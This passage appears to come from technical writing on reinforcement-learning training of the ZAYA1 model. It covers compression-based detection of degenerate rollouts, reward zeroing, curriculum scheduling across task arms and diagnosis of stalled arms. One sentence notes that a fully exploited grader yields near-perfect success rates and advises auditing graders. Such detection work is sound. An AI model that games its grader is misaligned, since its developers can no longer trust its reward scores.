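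ZAYA1's developers monitored the text of the rollouts as well as the scores. Their program tried to compress each section of a rollout using the text just before it. If a section shrank to less than 5 percent of its size, the program treated it as degenerate repetition and set the rollout's reward to zero, even if the final answer was right. The developers also tracked the share of rare tokens, because it often rose before other signs of failure appeared. In early stress tests, rollouts kept growing longer without earning more reward. The developers attributed this to a penalty term in the reward and left that term out of the final training.

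Such corrections can distort the schedule. When the program sets many of an arm's rewards to zero, the arm's measured success rate falls, and a scheduler that responds to change in either direction may train on that arm more. The log should therefore include the number of corrected rollouts for each arm, and the program should exclude those rollouts from the scheduler's signal.

The trainer should diagnose a stalled arm before the scheduler acts on it. ZAYA1's developers could usually trace a plateau to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible within the rollout limit, or faults in the grader or data. A success rate near 1 suggests that the problems are too easy, and a rate near 0 suggests that they are effectively impossible, though a fully exploited grader also produces a rate near 1. If the rate stalls in the middle while the absolute advantage stays high,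 the trainer should suspect the grader and hold the arm at its sampling floor until an audit clears the grader.
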